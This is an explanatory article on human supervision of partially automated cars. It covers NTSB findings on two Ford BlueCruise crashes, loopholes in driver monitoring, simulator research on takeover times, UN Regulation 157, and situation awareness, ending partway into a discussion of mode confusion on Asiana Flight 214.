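The monitoring system warned the driver 26 seconds before impact, and her eyes were back on the road within three seconds. For the last five seconds before impact, it recorded her gaze as continuously on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the only photograph the camera saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

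Investigators tested whether that object could have been a phone. They put a man of similar height in a parked Mach-E, copied the woman's posture from the photograph and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object above the wheel that blocks her view of the road.

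This single case, of one man in a stationary car, proves that the loophole exists but not that the woman was using it. Phone records show that she was not calling or texting when she crashed, and investigators could not get into her phone to check for other activity. The NTSB therefore calls phone use likely rather than certain, which seems fair given the photograph. Alcohol could also explain why she did not react, and nobody can separate the two effects.

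Ford's design also let her drive about 27 miles an hour over the speed limit. The car had an optional cruise control function that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise worked without it. The NTSB inferred that this function was off, because it allows at most 20 miles an hour over the limit. Even with it on, she could have driven at 65 in a 45 mile-an-hour zone. The roadworks did not change how BlueCruise worked or how soon it warned her.

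### The drivers who swerved

In both cases a car ahead of the Ford got past the stopped vehicles. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet Cruze, which had no cruise control, changed lanes faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. She then saw another vehicle hit the Honda in her mirror, and her estimates of the delay ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. With a gap that long, her car was probably not hiding the Honda from the Ford driver until the last moment. Together with the long view and the lighting, her manoeuvre is good evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, or at least started to avoid it.

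The Philadelphia evidence is weaker because a Hyundai Genesis may have blocked the Ford driver's view of the Elantra until quite late. The Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. Two seconds before the Ford's impact, the Ford's sensors still detected a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, just beyond the Elantra and one lane over. The recording is too short to show when the Genesis moved aside. If the Genesis had not blocked her view, the curve of the road would have let the Ford driver see the Elantra for about 5 seconds at her speed, or 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

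The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had "adequate opportunity" to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. Its reasoning about the Philadelphia crash depends heavily on the assumption that a sober driver would have kept to 45 miles an hour and treated the Genesis's swerve as a warning. An attentive driver travelling at 72 miles an hour might still have crashed.

Neither swerve shows how well an attentive supervisor would have done. The Cruze driver was controlling her own speed, so she knew that her car would not slow down unless she braked. A person supervising BlueCruise has to see the stopped car and also realise that the automation will not brake for it, and she may lose a second or more waiting to find out.

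### The NTSB's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and her distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the system and misuse of it. Her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed.

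The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitoring in its new cars count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction, and time its warnings to minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. It also wanted BlueCruise to work only with emergency braking switched on, and with tighter limits on speeding. It recommended that NHTSA require similar monitoring in every new car with partial automation, along with better crash data, and that the Department of Transportation issue industry-wide guidelines, including maximum speeds that match what the safety systems can handle. The NTSB has no power to order these changes.

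Ford told CarPro that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". It also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". That is misleading about San Antonio, where the drunk driver was in the stopped Honda and police saw no signs of intoxication in the man using BlueCruise. According to Shepardson at Reuters, Ford made the narrower and accurate point that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

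Ford's point about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about the design. Ford designed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds, and a car that works as intended can still let a driver look away for most of half a minute.

### What stricter rules ask for

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings for new cars, already requires eye-tracking for its top rating. The NTSB compares the rules that the eye-tracking must meet with Ford's 2022 system.

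| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they reach 10 seconds within a 30-second period |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Recorded as looking at the road | Must be detected |

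The cumulative rule addresses what went wrong in San Antonio. The driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, and none of his final glances at the road lasted close to two seconds. A system that met the European rule would probably have warned him again in time. It is less certain that he would have looked up soon enough and for long enough, since he had already returned to the screen after two warnings.

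The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement also covers manual driving. The United States has no equivalent standard, although NHTSA presented early results from its research on driver monitoring in November 2025.

Ratings in the United States come from private organisations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, began rating partial automation systems in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, has run its own ratings since 2023. The two have sometimes disagreed about the same car, but both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals. Because a good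 rating means only that a system is better than most others, a well-rated system may still not keep drivers attentive enough.

### Do drivers change their behaviour?

Drivers often respond to a warning quickly. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice warned the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. The Philadelphia driver looked up within about three seconds of her warning, even though she was drunk. But a warning works only if the driver keeps paying attention afterwards. The Philadelphia driver crashed 26 seconds after her warning without reacting, and the San Antonio driver crashed 8 seconds after his last warning to look at the road.

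Drivers can also come to treat the first warning as part of the routine. In a 2025 study of how drivers adapt to these safeguards over time, Mueller and colleagues looked at a system that requires hands on the wheel. The NTSB reports that drivers received the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at motorway speed. People who meant to keep their hands on the wheel would not need reminding that often. It seems likelier that many of them took their hands off until the warning came, touched the wheel, and took them off again. The warnings may still have helped by limiting how long each lapse lasted.

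IIHS researchers have also lent people cars for four weeks at a time to study how they drive on ordinary roads. Drivers in these trials handled phones and in-car screens more when partial automation was on. In a trial published in 2025, drivers of a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption did this considerably more than drivers of an older system from the same carmaker. These trials add to the laboratory evidence that people pay less attention when they supervise a more capable machine. They do not isolate the effect of monitoring, because the cars also differed in other ways.

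Owners' beliefs about their cars also matter. In a 2024 IIHS survey, regular users of three carmakers' systems said they were more likely to do other things while the automation was on, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the carmaker, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. Advertising may encourage this. Fortune (2026) describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to her children in the back. The camera in her car would start its timer, but the commercial gives the impression that drivers have little to watch for.

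Crash records do not yet show whether driver monitoring saves lives. In 2024, the IIHS reported that partial automation did not reduce crash rates in Nissan and BMW models compared with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current driver-monitoring cameras. The NTSB cites no study comparing crash rates under strict and lenient monitoring, the comparison a regulator would most want.

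Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers reached that total in about five years. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its partial automation to NHTSA. That looks like a small number for the distance, but the count may be incomplete, since Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Hands-free BlueCruise also works only on motorways with separate entrance and exit ramps, which are safer than most roads, so comparing it with all driving would make it look safer than it is.

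### Better monitoring or a different task?

The case for stricter monitoring is that both Ford drivers avoided warnings through known loopholes that engineers know how to close. Software can add up glances away from the road and require a two-second look at the road before resetting, and a camera with a better view could spot a phone. Even an imperfect system helps if it shortens long glances away from the road, because the chance of missing a hazard rises with the time spent looking elsewhere. In a 2006 simulator study, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds and none crashed.

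The opposing view is that monitoring tries to make people do a task they cannot do well. The NTSB accepts much of this, writing that people's limited vigilance leaves them "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". It distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintended mind-wandering. A camera can discourage texting but does little about mind-wandering, and a stricter system might even teach drivers to keep their eyes forward while thinking about something else. Stricter rules also produce more false alarms, for example when a driver looks out a side window for longer than usual, and drivers who hear many false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

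One response is to give the driver something to do. Some systems let her steer along with the automation, and hold the lane less precisely as a result. A 2024 study by Fuchs and colleagues found that this shared steering kept drivers more engaged, apparently because they could feel that the car was imperfect. The NTSB considers such designs stronger than telling drivers to pay attention. But they work only when the driver's hands are on the wheel, and carmakers sell hands-free driving because customers like it. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next generation of BlueCruise will handle interchanges and merges, which would leave the driver with even less to do while she supervises.

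The two views conflict less than they seem to. Regulators have good reason to demand stricter monitoring, because millions of people already use these systems and closing the loopholes would probably prevent some crashes. But however good the camera is, a carmaker should not rely on the driver's attention alone to protect against a hazard as ordinary as a stopped car. From September 2029, a US standard will require automatic emergency braking on most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, and at least to activate at speeds up to 90. The NTSB calculated that if the brakes came on 146 feet (45 metres) before the Honda, a car travelling at 74 miles an hour, about the speed of the San Antonio crash, would hit it at about 39, even if the driver never looked up. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

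## How many seconds does a person need to take over?

In experiments, drivers start to brake or steer an average of 2.7 seconds after a takeover request or the first sign of a hazard. Some take more than ten seconds, and a distracted driver may need 12 to 15 seconds to respond and check her mirror and speed. Nearly all of these figures come from simulators, and in most of the experiments the car alerted the driver to take over. Researchers know much less about how fast people react when the system fails without warning.

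### The time sum

An intervention prevents harm only if its parts fit into the time available:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the machine's response < time budget

Takeover time consists of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Noticing lasts from the first signal, such as a warning tone or the sight of a stopped car, until the person perceives it. Understanding means working out what is wrong and what else is nearby. Deciding means choosing a response, such as braking or changing lanes. Acting covers the movement of hands and feet up to the first effective input. These parts overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what she sees, so researchers usually measure the total and a few visible milestones.

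The time budget runs from the same first signal to the moment when harm would occur if nobody acted. The machine's response is whatever the car still has to do after the driver's first input. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. It would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds at its original speed, so the sum should include *v*/2*a* seconds for braking. At 120 kilometres an hour, with hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, that is 2.4 seconds. If the car gives five seconds' warning of an obstacle, the driver has 2.6 seconds for everything else, unless she can steer around it.

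The same sum applies to other supervisors, but a remote operator also has to add the network delay, and someone beside a robot the time the arm takes to stop.

### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that many later ones have copied. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees rode along a three-lane motorway at 120 kilometres an hour while doing a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, as a tone and a symbol signalled the driver to take over. When the signal came, half the participants were five seconds from the crash and the other half were seven seconds away. A comparison group drove the same route manually, without a warning tone.

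Drivers given five seconds to take over made their first deliberate input after 2.1 seconds on average, while those given seven took 2.9. The seven-second group therefore used about 0.8 of its two extra seconds to take over and kept 1.2 for the manoeuvre. People take longer when they have more time, so engineers can't look up a fixed takeover time.

The manoeuvres were rough. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared among drivers given five seconds to take over, against 2.9 among people who met the same situation while driving by hand. With seven seconds, the average was 5.7, against 1.8 for those driving by hand. Three people in the five-second group either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had kept the next lane empty, but on a real motorway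 some of these drivers might have hit a car in their blind spot.

Gold and colleagues concluded that people given less warning take over faster but generally worse. Their evidence that people do worse is thin, since the difference in acceleration between the two warning times could easily be chance, with only 15 and 13 people in the analysis. The difference from manual driving was statistically significant for both warning times, so two more seconds of warning did not make up for not having been in control of the car. However, only 13 people in the analysis drove manually.

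### What makes a takeover slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car. The experiments had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times for different conditions. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds.

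They also built a statistical model to separate the influences on takeover time. Its baseline is a driver using conditional automation or higher, who hears an audible request while doing a visual task with her hands free. A collision is at most eight seconds away, and she has no other traffic to consider. The model predicts that she will take 2.15 seconds. Changing one condition at a time gives these predictions:

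| Change from the baseline | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Low urgency (15 seconds or more, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 seconds |
| Medium urgency (8 to 15 seconds) | 2.75 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| No audible request | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver must take other road users into account | 2.58 seconds |
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
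| Partial automation | 1.62 seconds |

Holding a phone or tablet delays a takeover more than looking at a fixed screen does, because the driver has to put the device down and move her arms to the wheel. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at experiments that tested both conditions, the delay from a handheld device was even longer, at 1.3 seconds. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if a takeover could be urgent. Age had no clear effect on takeover time, even in studies that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly, but they may also be more cautious and take over sooner than they have to.

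People took over about one second faster the second time than the first. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the published times come from drivers who had just practiced. An owner who has not had to take over for three months is closer to a first-time participant.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

A warning long enough for the average driver can be too short for some others. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 takeovers take 2.5 seconds and the other ten take 12. The average is 2.6 seconds, which looks safe with a seven-second warning, but ten drivers are still not in control when they reach the obstacle. If a better warning tone makes the other 990 drivers half a second faster, the average falls to 2.1 seconds, but the same ten drivers still take over too late.

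Real takeover times have a long tail of this sort. For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway, who either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the car prompted them to resume control. The cars travelled at 70 miles (113 kilometres) an hour, there was no emergency, and drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers who had been reading were slower than those who had been monitoring, and their times varied more.

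The university's summary overstates the result by calling this the time drivers "needed". Nobody was in danger, and the person who took 25.7 seconds might have been much quicker with a crash ahead. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues estimate in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that removing time pressure adds 2.1 to 3.5 seconds for the median driver. But a car about to leave the motorway also has to hand over to a driver who feels no urgency. If it allows only seven seconds, it may startle her into braking or swerving when nothing is wrong.

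Published averages also leave out the worst cases. A participant who did not react before the simulated collision had no takeover time to record, so researchers left her out of the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe. They also found that takeover times varied more in conditions with longer average times (a correlation of 0.82). Anything that slows the average driver, such as holding a tablet, therefore probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

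### Hands on the wheel before control of the car

A driver can grip the wheel by reflex before she knows where the other cars are. *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, describes a simulator study that measured the delay between the two. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 for the German insurers' accident research unit. One group drove by hand and another monitored the automation. The other two groups read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet, a game the researchers chose because people find it hard to put down. The car handed control back five times to each person who used the automation, each time in a different situation.

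The results give the time by which 90 per cent of drivers had completed each step, which is more informative about safety than an average. After a highly distracting drive, they had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. They took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at a mirror and the speedometer as well, up to 5 seconds longer than people driving by hand in the same situation. Even drivers who had only been monitoring the automation reacted later than those driving by hand.

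These glances are an imperfect sign of awareness, since an experienced driver can roughly judge her speed without looking at the speedometer. But a driver who changes lanes after eight seconds without having looked in a mirror is relying on luck to avoid a collision.

The delay did not clearly cause more crashes. *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, the insurers' own summary (UDV), reports that some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over, but about as often as in manual driving. The simulated car may have helped, because while the automation was on, it braked hard by itself before getting too close to the vehicle in front. The insurers recommend keeping such emergency functions active after the driver takes over.

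### Do simulator times hold on real roads?

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Takeover times measured in a simulator could be too long, because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone and participants may hurry less than they would on a road, or too short, because participants have more reason to expect trouble. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and elaborate simulators after controlling for other factors. They think simulators probably show correctly what makes people slower, even if the times themselves are inaccurate.

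Some evidence from real roads shows much faster takeovers. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis, and attribute the gap to the difference between real cars and simulators. But the people in those cars were test drivers paid to watch the road, while many simulator participants were reading or playing games. The average is therefore evidence of how quickly an alert professional can take over, but it is little guide to how quickly an owner using a tablet would.

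The test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues comes closer to an ordinary takeover, because its participants had been playing a game on a tablet. They began steering no later than they did in manual driving, but their speeds and accelerations were slightly higher. The test was undemanding, with speeds of 60 to 70 kilometres an hour and 9 to 11 seconds between the takeover request and the first traffic cone.

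Drivers did worse when real cars malfunctioned. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes a study with the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA in which people were only partly able to take over quickly and safely when the technology failed. DEKRA's *Automated driving*, which covers the same four test-track scenarios, reports that taking over was sometimes very difficult even for drivers who had nothing else to do. Thomas Wagner, DEKRA's chief traffic psychologist, concluded that no approved system should require a driver to take over suddenly.

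Simulators are therefore a reasonable way to compare a tone with a vibration, or a tablet with a fixed screen, but a poor way to determine how many seconds the slowest drivers need in everyday driving, when they may be tired, drunk or asleep.

### How much warning should a car give?

Liang and colleagues divide the warning period, or time budget, into a predicted takeover time and a buffer in which the driver completes the manoeuvre. They calculated the buffer for ten studies by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget each study recommended. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended budgets left another 6 seconds after they had touched the controls, for a total of nearly 9.

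The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies used different speeds and definitions of success. In eight of the eleven studies that the review tabulates, the researchers recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested. Finding that people do better with seven seconds than with four doesn't show that seven is enough.

No single warning time would suit every driver, and Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt its warning to the driver. If a camera showed the driver holding a tablet, the request to take over would come earlier. They also expect very early requests to work badly, because drivers may dismiss them as false alarms. That seems plausible, but the review only sketches the curve relating warning time to results and leaves others to measure it. An adaptive car would also need to predict how quickly a particular driver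 will respond that day, and a wrong prediction could leave the driver too little time.

The warning time depends on how early the car can identify the need for a handover. At 120 kilometres an hour, it must detect an obstacle 233 metres ahead to give seven seconds' warning. De Winter and colleagues doubt that cars will be able to do this reliably. They also ask why a car that can detect a hazard so far ahead should hand over to a person when it could simply brake. This objection is hard to answer when the hazard is a stopped vehicle. Handing over makes more sense at a motorway exit or planned roadworks, where the car can easily give 20 seconds' warning or more by using a map.

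### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Germany approved Europe's first conditional automation system in December 2021, as DEKRA notes. The international rule for such systems is UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. It first covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime, though it may slow down, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds of issuing the demand.

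If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared, unless the driver takes over first. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

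At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². It must therefore issue the takeover request at least 524 metres before a planned event to be able to stop in time. In the German study, 90 per cent of distracted drivers switched off the automation in less than ten seconds. They took 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and their speed, so a driver who takes over at the last moment may still not know what is behind her.

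The rule is sensible because it uses the driver's response but never relies on it as the only protection. Its weakness is that the transition starts only if the car detects that it needs one. The rule also does not apply to partial automation such as BlueCruise.

### When no warning comes

In studies that tested takeovers both with and without a request, the request made drivers about 0.6 seconds faster. Of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis, 486 came from drivers who had received a request. Those averaged 2.75 seconds, against 2.40 for the other 34, but this comparison is misleading because experiments without requests more often used partial automation, where drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

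Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested silent failures. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty people each experienced 12 failures at 70 miles an hour in a moving simulator. Each time, the automation switched off without a sound and the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift. In one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

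Every driver eventually noticed every failure, though they took longer and left their lane more often when doing the arrows task. But the researchers had told them that the automation would fail, and it did so every one to three minutes. There was also no obstacle to hit, so noticing a failure late could not cause a collision.

Drivers respond faster when a failure is more obvious. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, report that people in earlier laboratory studies corrected urgent, obvious steering errors within about one to two seconds. In their own simulator experiment, a car rounding a bend began to drift towards the edge of the road, at a rate that varied between trials. When the drift was slower, drivers took longer to respond and their response times varied more. A mild failure gives a driver more time, but she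 loses some of it because the failure is harder to notice. *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures* found a similar pattern for braking after adaptive cruise control failed.

Using a model based on their results, Mole and colleagues then predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on the road. This is worrying because their participants had good reason to be alert. Each trial lasted only 15 seconds and contained a steering error, although some errors were negligible.

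Drivers may also see a hazard and leave the car to deal with it. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had a car ask 32 people to monitor the road without asking them to take over. Two seconds later, a pedestrian stepped into the lane or a compressor rolled into it, four seconds ahead of the car. Drivers who were only watching did nothing in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 2 of 20 for drivers who also had their hands on the wheel. Everyone in the comparison group, who drove by hand, avoided the hazard.

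Some participants had expected the automation to deal with the hazard. The simulation may have encouraged this expectation, since the pedestrian stopped one metre into the lane and the car would just have missed him. The difference between hands on and hands off could be due to chance. Drivers who intervened did so on average 2.1 seconds after the hazard began to move, only 0.4 seconds later than people driving by hand, but this average excludes the 12 cases out of 53 in which the driver did not intervene.

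### A stopped car at 75 miles an hour

At 75 miles (121 kilometres) an hour, a car travels 33.5 metres every second. If it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 80 metres to stop. The table converts some of the takeover times above into distances.

| Takeover time | Where the figure comes from | Distance before the driver acts | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 seconds | Average in companies' test cars | 38 metres | 118 metres |
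| 2.72 seconds | Average in the meta-analysis | 91 metres | 171 metres |
| 8 seconds | 90 per cent of distracted drivers had switched off the automation | 268 metres | 348 metres |
| 15 seconds | 90 per cent had also checked a mirror and the speedometer | 503 metres | 583 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | Slowest driver without urgency | 861 metres | 941 metres |

The two Ford crashes give realistic distances to compare with these. In San Antonio, the driver could have seen the stopped Honda from about 400 metres away, or for about 12 seconds, which is enough for the first three rows of the table. In Philadelphia, the road curved, so the driver could see at most about 160 metres ahead. A test driver with the average time of 1.14 seconds could stop within that distance. Someone who took 2.72 seconds would have 69 metres left for braking and would hit the stopped car at about 28 miles (45 kilometres)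 an hour, unless they steered around it.

Recognising that a car has stopped is also harder than seeing it. To a driver approaching at this speed from 400 metres away, a stopped car looks only 9 per cent wider after one second, and she can easily mistake it for moving traffic. From 100 metres away, it looks 50 per cent wider after a second, but at 100 metres she already has only 20 metres left before she must brake. She travels another 33.5 metres for each second she waits to see whether the automation will brake.

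Driving more slowly helps more than any warning tone did in these experiments. A driver who can see 160 metres ahead at 75 miles an hour has 2.4 seconds to notice the stopped car, understand that her own car will not brake, and press the pedal. At 45 miles an hour, the speed limit where the Philadelphia crash happened, she would have 6.5 seconds.

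## What must a supervisor see and understand in order to intervene?

To intervene, a supervisor has to know what is happening around the machine and what the machine will do about it. She can often see the surroundings for herself, but she has to infer the machine's next action from its behaviour, a display or her training, and any of these can mislead her. A driver who sees a stopped car in time may still hit it because she expects her own car to brake. In a test-track study by Volvo researchers, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle in their lane even though they had looked at it.

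### Three levels of situation awareness

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the most widely used account of what a supervisor needs to know. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes its three levels. At the first, perception, the supervisor detects the relevant things around her. At the second, comprehension, she combines them into an understanding of what is happening. At the third, projection, she predicts how the situation will develop if nobody acts. Comprehension depends on perception, and projection depends on both.

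Suppose a driver is supervising partial automation at 110 kilometres an hour, and a lorry has stopped in her lane with its hazard lights on. She perceives the flashing lights, comprehends that the lorry is stationary and that her car is not slowing down, and projects that the car will hit the lorry in about six seconds. She could go wrong at any level, by looking at the navigation screen, mistaking the lorry for slow traffic, or assuming that her car will stop.

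Suppose a robot arm is lifting boxes off a pallet, and a worker reaches behind the pallet for something he has dropped. The boxes hide him from the robot's camera, but the arm happens to pause between two movements. The operator sees the worker and the motionless arm, and may think the robot has stopped for him. To foresee the collision, she has to know why the arm paused, which she can't tell by looking at it.

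Both supervisors need six kinds of information.

| What the supervisor must know | Car | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | A lorry has stopped in the lane | A worker is behind the pallet |
| What the machine has perceived | No obstacle | Only boxes |
| What it intends to do | Keep its lane and speed | Swing back for the next box |
| Which mode it is in | Steering and speed control are both on | Automatic operation, between two movements |
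| How sure it is | It reports no doubt, because it has not registered the lorry | It reports no doubt, because it has not registered the worker |
| What will happen if nobody acts | A collision at full speed | The arm hits the worker |

A display of what the machine perceives cannot replace a direct view. Stanford Law School gives the example of a safety system that relies on the same camera as the robot. If a pallet blocks the camera, the safety system may confirm the robot's mistake. An operator who watches only the robot's camera feed has the same problem, and a remote assistant may too. The most useful warning sign is a difference between the display and the direct view, such as a lorry that is on the road but missing from the car's display.

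Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. A screen that showed all six kinds of information would take some of the attention the driver needs for the road.

### Eyes on the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself around a rural test track, following another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The Volvo drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it. Participants could glimpse the obstacle earlier, from a bend about 14 seconds away.

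In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise, and the Volvo braked by itself. Only one person steered before the car braked. At some point in the drive, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments, the Volvo did not brake, so the 76 participants had to act. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual on the car's limits and received a warning whenever they looked away for too long. Five of them hit the bag. The other 60 were told in a half-hour training session that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Half of these people also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30. There was no sign that holding the wheel helped, though the difference between the groups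 could easily be due to chance.

The warnings kept people's eyes on the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, participants who received them looked ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. The five people who hit the bag in the second experiment looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. One of them said they had been about to steer but thought the car would. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

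Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted what the car would do. Half an hour of flawless driving had led them to trust it despite the instructions. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and those who avoided the obstacle rated it at 3.8.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because participants gave them after the event, and some may have cited trust to explain a crash. Some also said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test. Nobody drove the route manually, so the study cannot show how many people would have crashed without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with partial automation and found that drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later with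 automation.

Inattention also played a part. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. The 28 per cent crash rate is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a real road, but the study does show that some people will watch an obstacle approach and wait for the car to deal with it.

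### What warnings and instructions can change

A warning to look at the road does not help a driver who is already looking at it and expects the car to brake for an obstacle. She needs a warning that the car will not brake, but the car cannot give one if it has not detected the obstacle.

Instructions have a different weakness, because a driver's later experience of the car can undermine them. Most participants in the third experiment were trained between one day and two weeks before the drive, and then watched the car do everything right. Victor and colleagues recommend that carmakers either build cars that do not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the car is only helping.

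Training may work better when drivers can see a failure coming. In a small experiment reported in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would fail. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those situations than when the automation failed unpredictably. These drivers had learned which situations to look for, whereas drivers in Volvo's study had to apply a general rule to an obstacle that the car ahead hid until the last three seconds.

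### Mode confusion on Asiana Flight 214

A supervisor may also misjudge what a machine will do because she is wrong about which mode it is in, an error that human-factors researchers call mode confusion. Mode confusion contributed to the crash of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013.

The pilot at the controls had logged more than 9,000 hours, but only 43 of them on the 777, according to UPI's report *NTSB* (2013). According to the NTSB's reconstruction, he selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. This mode flies the aircraft to an altitude the crew has set, and the aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

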